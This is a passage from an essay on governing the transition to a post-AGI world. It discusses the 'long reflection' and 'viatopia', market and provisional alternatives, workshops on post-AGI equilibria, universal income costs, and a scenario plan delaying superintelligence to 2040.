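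The long reflection has a more serious version of this problem. To stay safe for centuries, humanity might have to settle who governs the world, who may leave Earth and which AI systems anyone may build. These are among the decisions the reflection was meant to inform. Hanson has objected to the long reflection partly because preventing people from making large changes in the meantime would take a powerful world government.

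### Who decides when to move on?

It would also be hard to tell whether society had reached a viatopia. People who don't know which future is best can't check whether they are on track for it. They can measure wealth and perhaps the risk of war, but they will disagree about whether better arguments are winning, because each side in a moral dispute thinks its own arguments are better.

MacAskill often writes about what "we" should aim for, and a reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that no such group exists. The reader argued that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss what to aim for and the rest agree on very little, so hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. The objection is too pessimistic about limited agreements, since countries with very different values have signed treaties against particular dangers. It is stronger against the idea that humanity could agree on when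 to stop reflecting.

A few people may end up deciding by default. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems that have a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies currently determine how those systems use that discretion. If the law lets the benefits office excuse a missed appointment for "good reason", the software's developer may largely determine what counts as a good reason in every office that buys the software.

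A waystation could also become the end state because people keep putting off leaving. Britain's Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary three-year measure. The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it. Parliament always has, because the tax now provides roughly a quarter of government revenue. Similarly, people in a safe and rich viatopia might see little reason to risk moving on, and whoever ran it would have a reason to keep it going.

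That might not be a bad result, but small yearly risks add up while a society waits, as with the traps described earlier. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of falling to a dictator comes to 63% over a thousand years. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the society were much safer than that, or if people could learn what they needed much sooner.

### Always provisional, or left to the market?

Another reader of the newsletter suggested viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never gives a final answer to how it should live. Nobody would then have to decide when to stop reflecting. It would also protect against leaving viatopia for a future that seemed splendid but was really narrow.

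This proposal would still need at least one permanent feature, the capacity to change. Most people also want some moral questions to stay settled, such as whether slavery should be banned.

Another reply relies on markets. Its proponent suggested that governments could prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and tax activities that harm others, then let the future emerge from what people buy and sell. This has the advantage of using existing institutions. For the benefits office, it might mean giving claimants vouchers and letting competing services handle their claims.

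The proponent at first claimed that markets without such failures would maximise social welfare. Another reader pointed out that economic theory shows only that such markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The society where ten people own everything, in the earlier example of two societies with identical machines, could be as efficient as the other. The proponent agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution. The market proposal therefore depends on governments continuing to redistribute, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would do.

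Charbel-Raphael would combine the approaches. Communities would try different ways of living, a "protopia budget" would pay for solving the most pressing problems, and viatopia would serve as a shared ideal. He sees the shared ideal as the hard part because shared values usually come from history rather than design. He does, however, cite the UN Charter as a precedent. Local experiments help only if their harms stay local. A town can safely try a new benefits system, but not an AI system that could spread beyond its borders.

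### Three workshops in search of a stable state

The workshops on post-AGI equilibria looked for destinations more directly. For the first, in July 2025, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asked which good equilibria are stable, "if any", and whether civilisation could end up in several very different ones. For the second, in December 2025, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* assumed that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control it or align it with their values. For the third, planned for May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asked whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that don't help anyone compete.

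At the first workshop, Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, and that people should aim for healthy unequal relationships like the one between parent and child. Parents, however, have evolved to love their children and expect them to grow up, and neither would automatically be true of AI and people. According to Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, when an audience member asked how to get such love and care started, Ngo replied that there was still a lot of work to do.

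Two other speakers disagreed about whether competing states could keep treating their citizens well. Morgan MacInnes argued that a seemingly harmless technology can reduce wellbeing if it gives an advantage to states that spend less on their people. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether this was a platitude or clearly wrong. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare survives in equilibrium when only two states compete. That condition is hard to meet in a world of almost 200 states, but it may be less unrealistic if only the United States and China matter for advanced AI.

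Other proposals were more like policies than stable states. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Beatrice Erkers described one future in which countries agree to limit AI agents and build AI tools instead, and another that relies on decentralised technology. Jacob Steinhardt wanted to fill the internet with examples of AI behaving well, so that later models would learn from them.

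Paying everyone an income is a more familiar candidate, but participants in the December workshop noted that it would be expensive worldwide. At $10 a day for 8 billion people, it would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. If the world economy grew tenfold, the same payment would take less than 3% of output. It might therefore be affordable at the destination but not when people first needed it.

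After the first workshop, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he wrote that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Elsewhere, he explained that relying on property rights is risky because a pensioner who loses their pension might starve, while someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage won't.

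At least one detailed plan has since appeared, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it, and calls it the least bad plan it knows. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the decade in between as a time for solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the transition reversible. This is close to a viatopia with a timetable. One reader objected that the plan assumes politicians will adopt the group's view of AI, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies.

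Even on this cautious path, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. The benefits office would by then be supporting most of the country, and a director who wanted human caseworkers back would find few candidates who had recently held a job.
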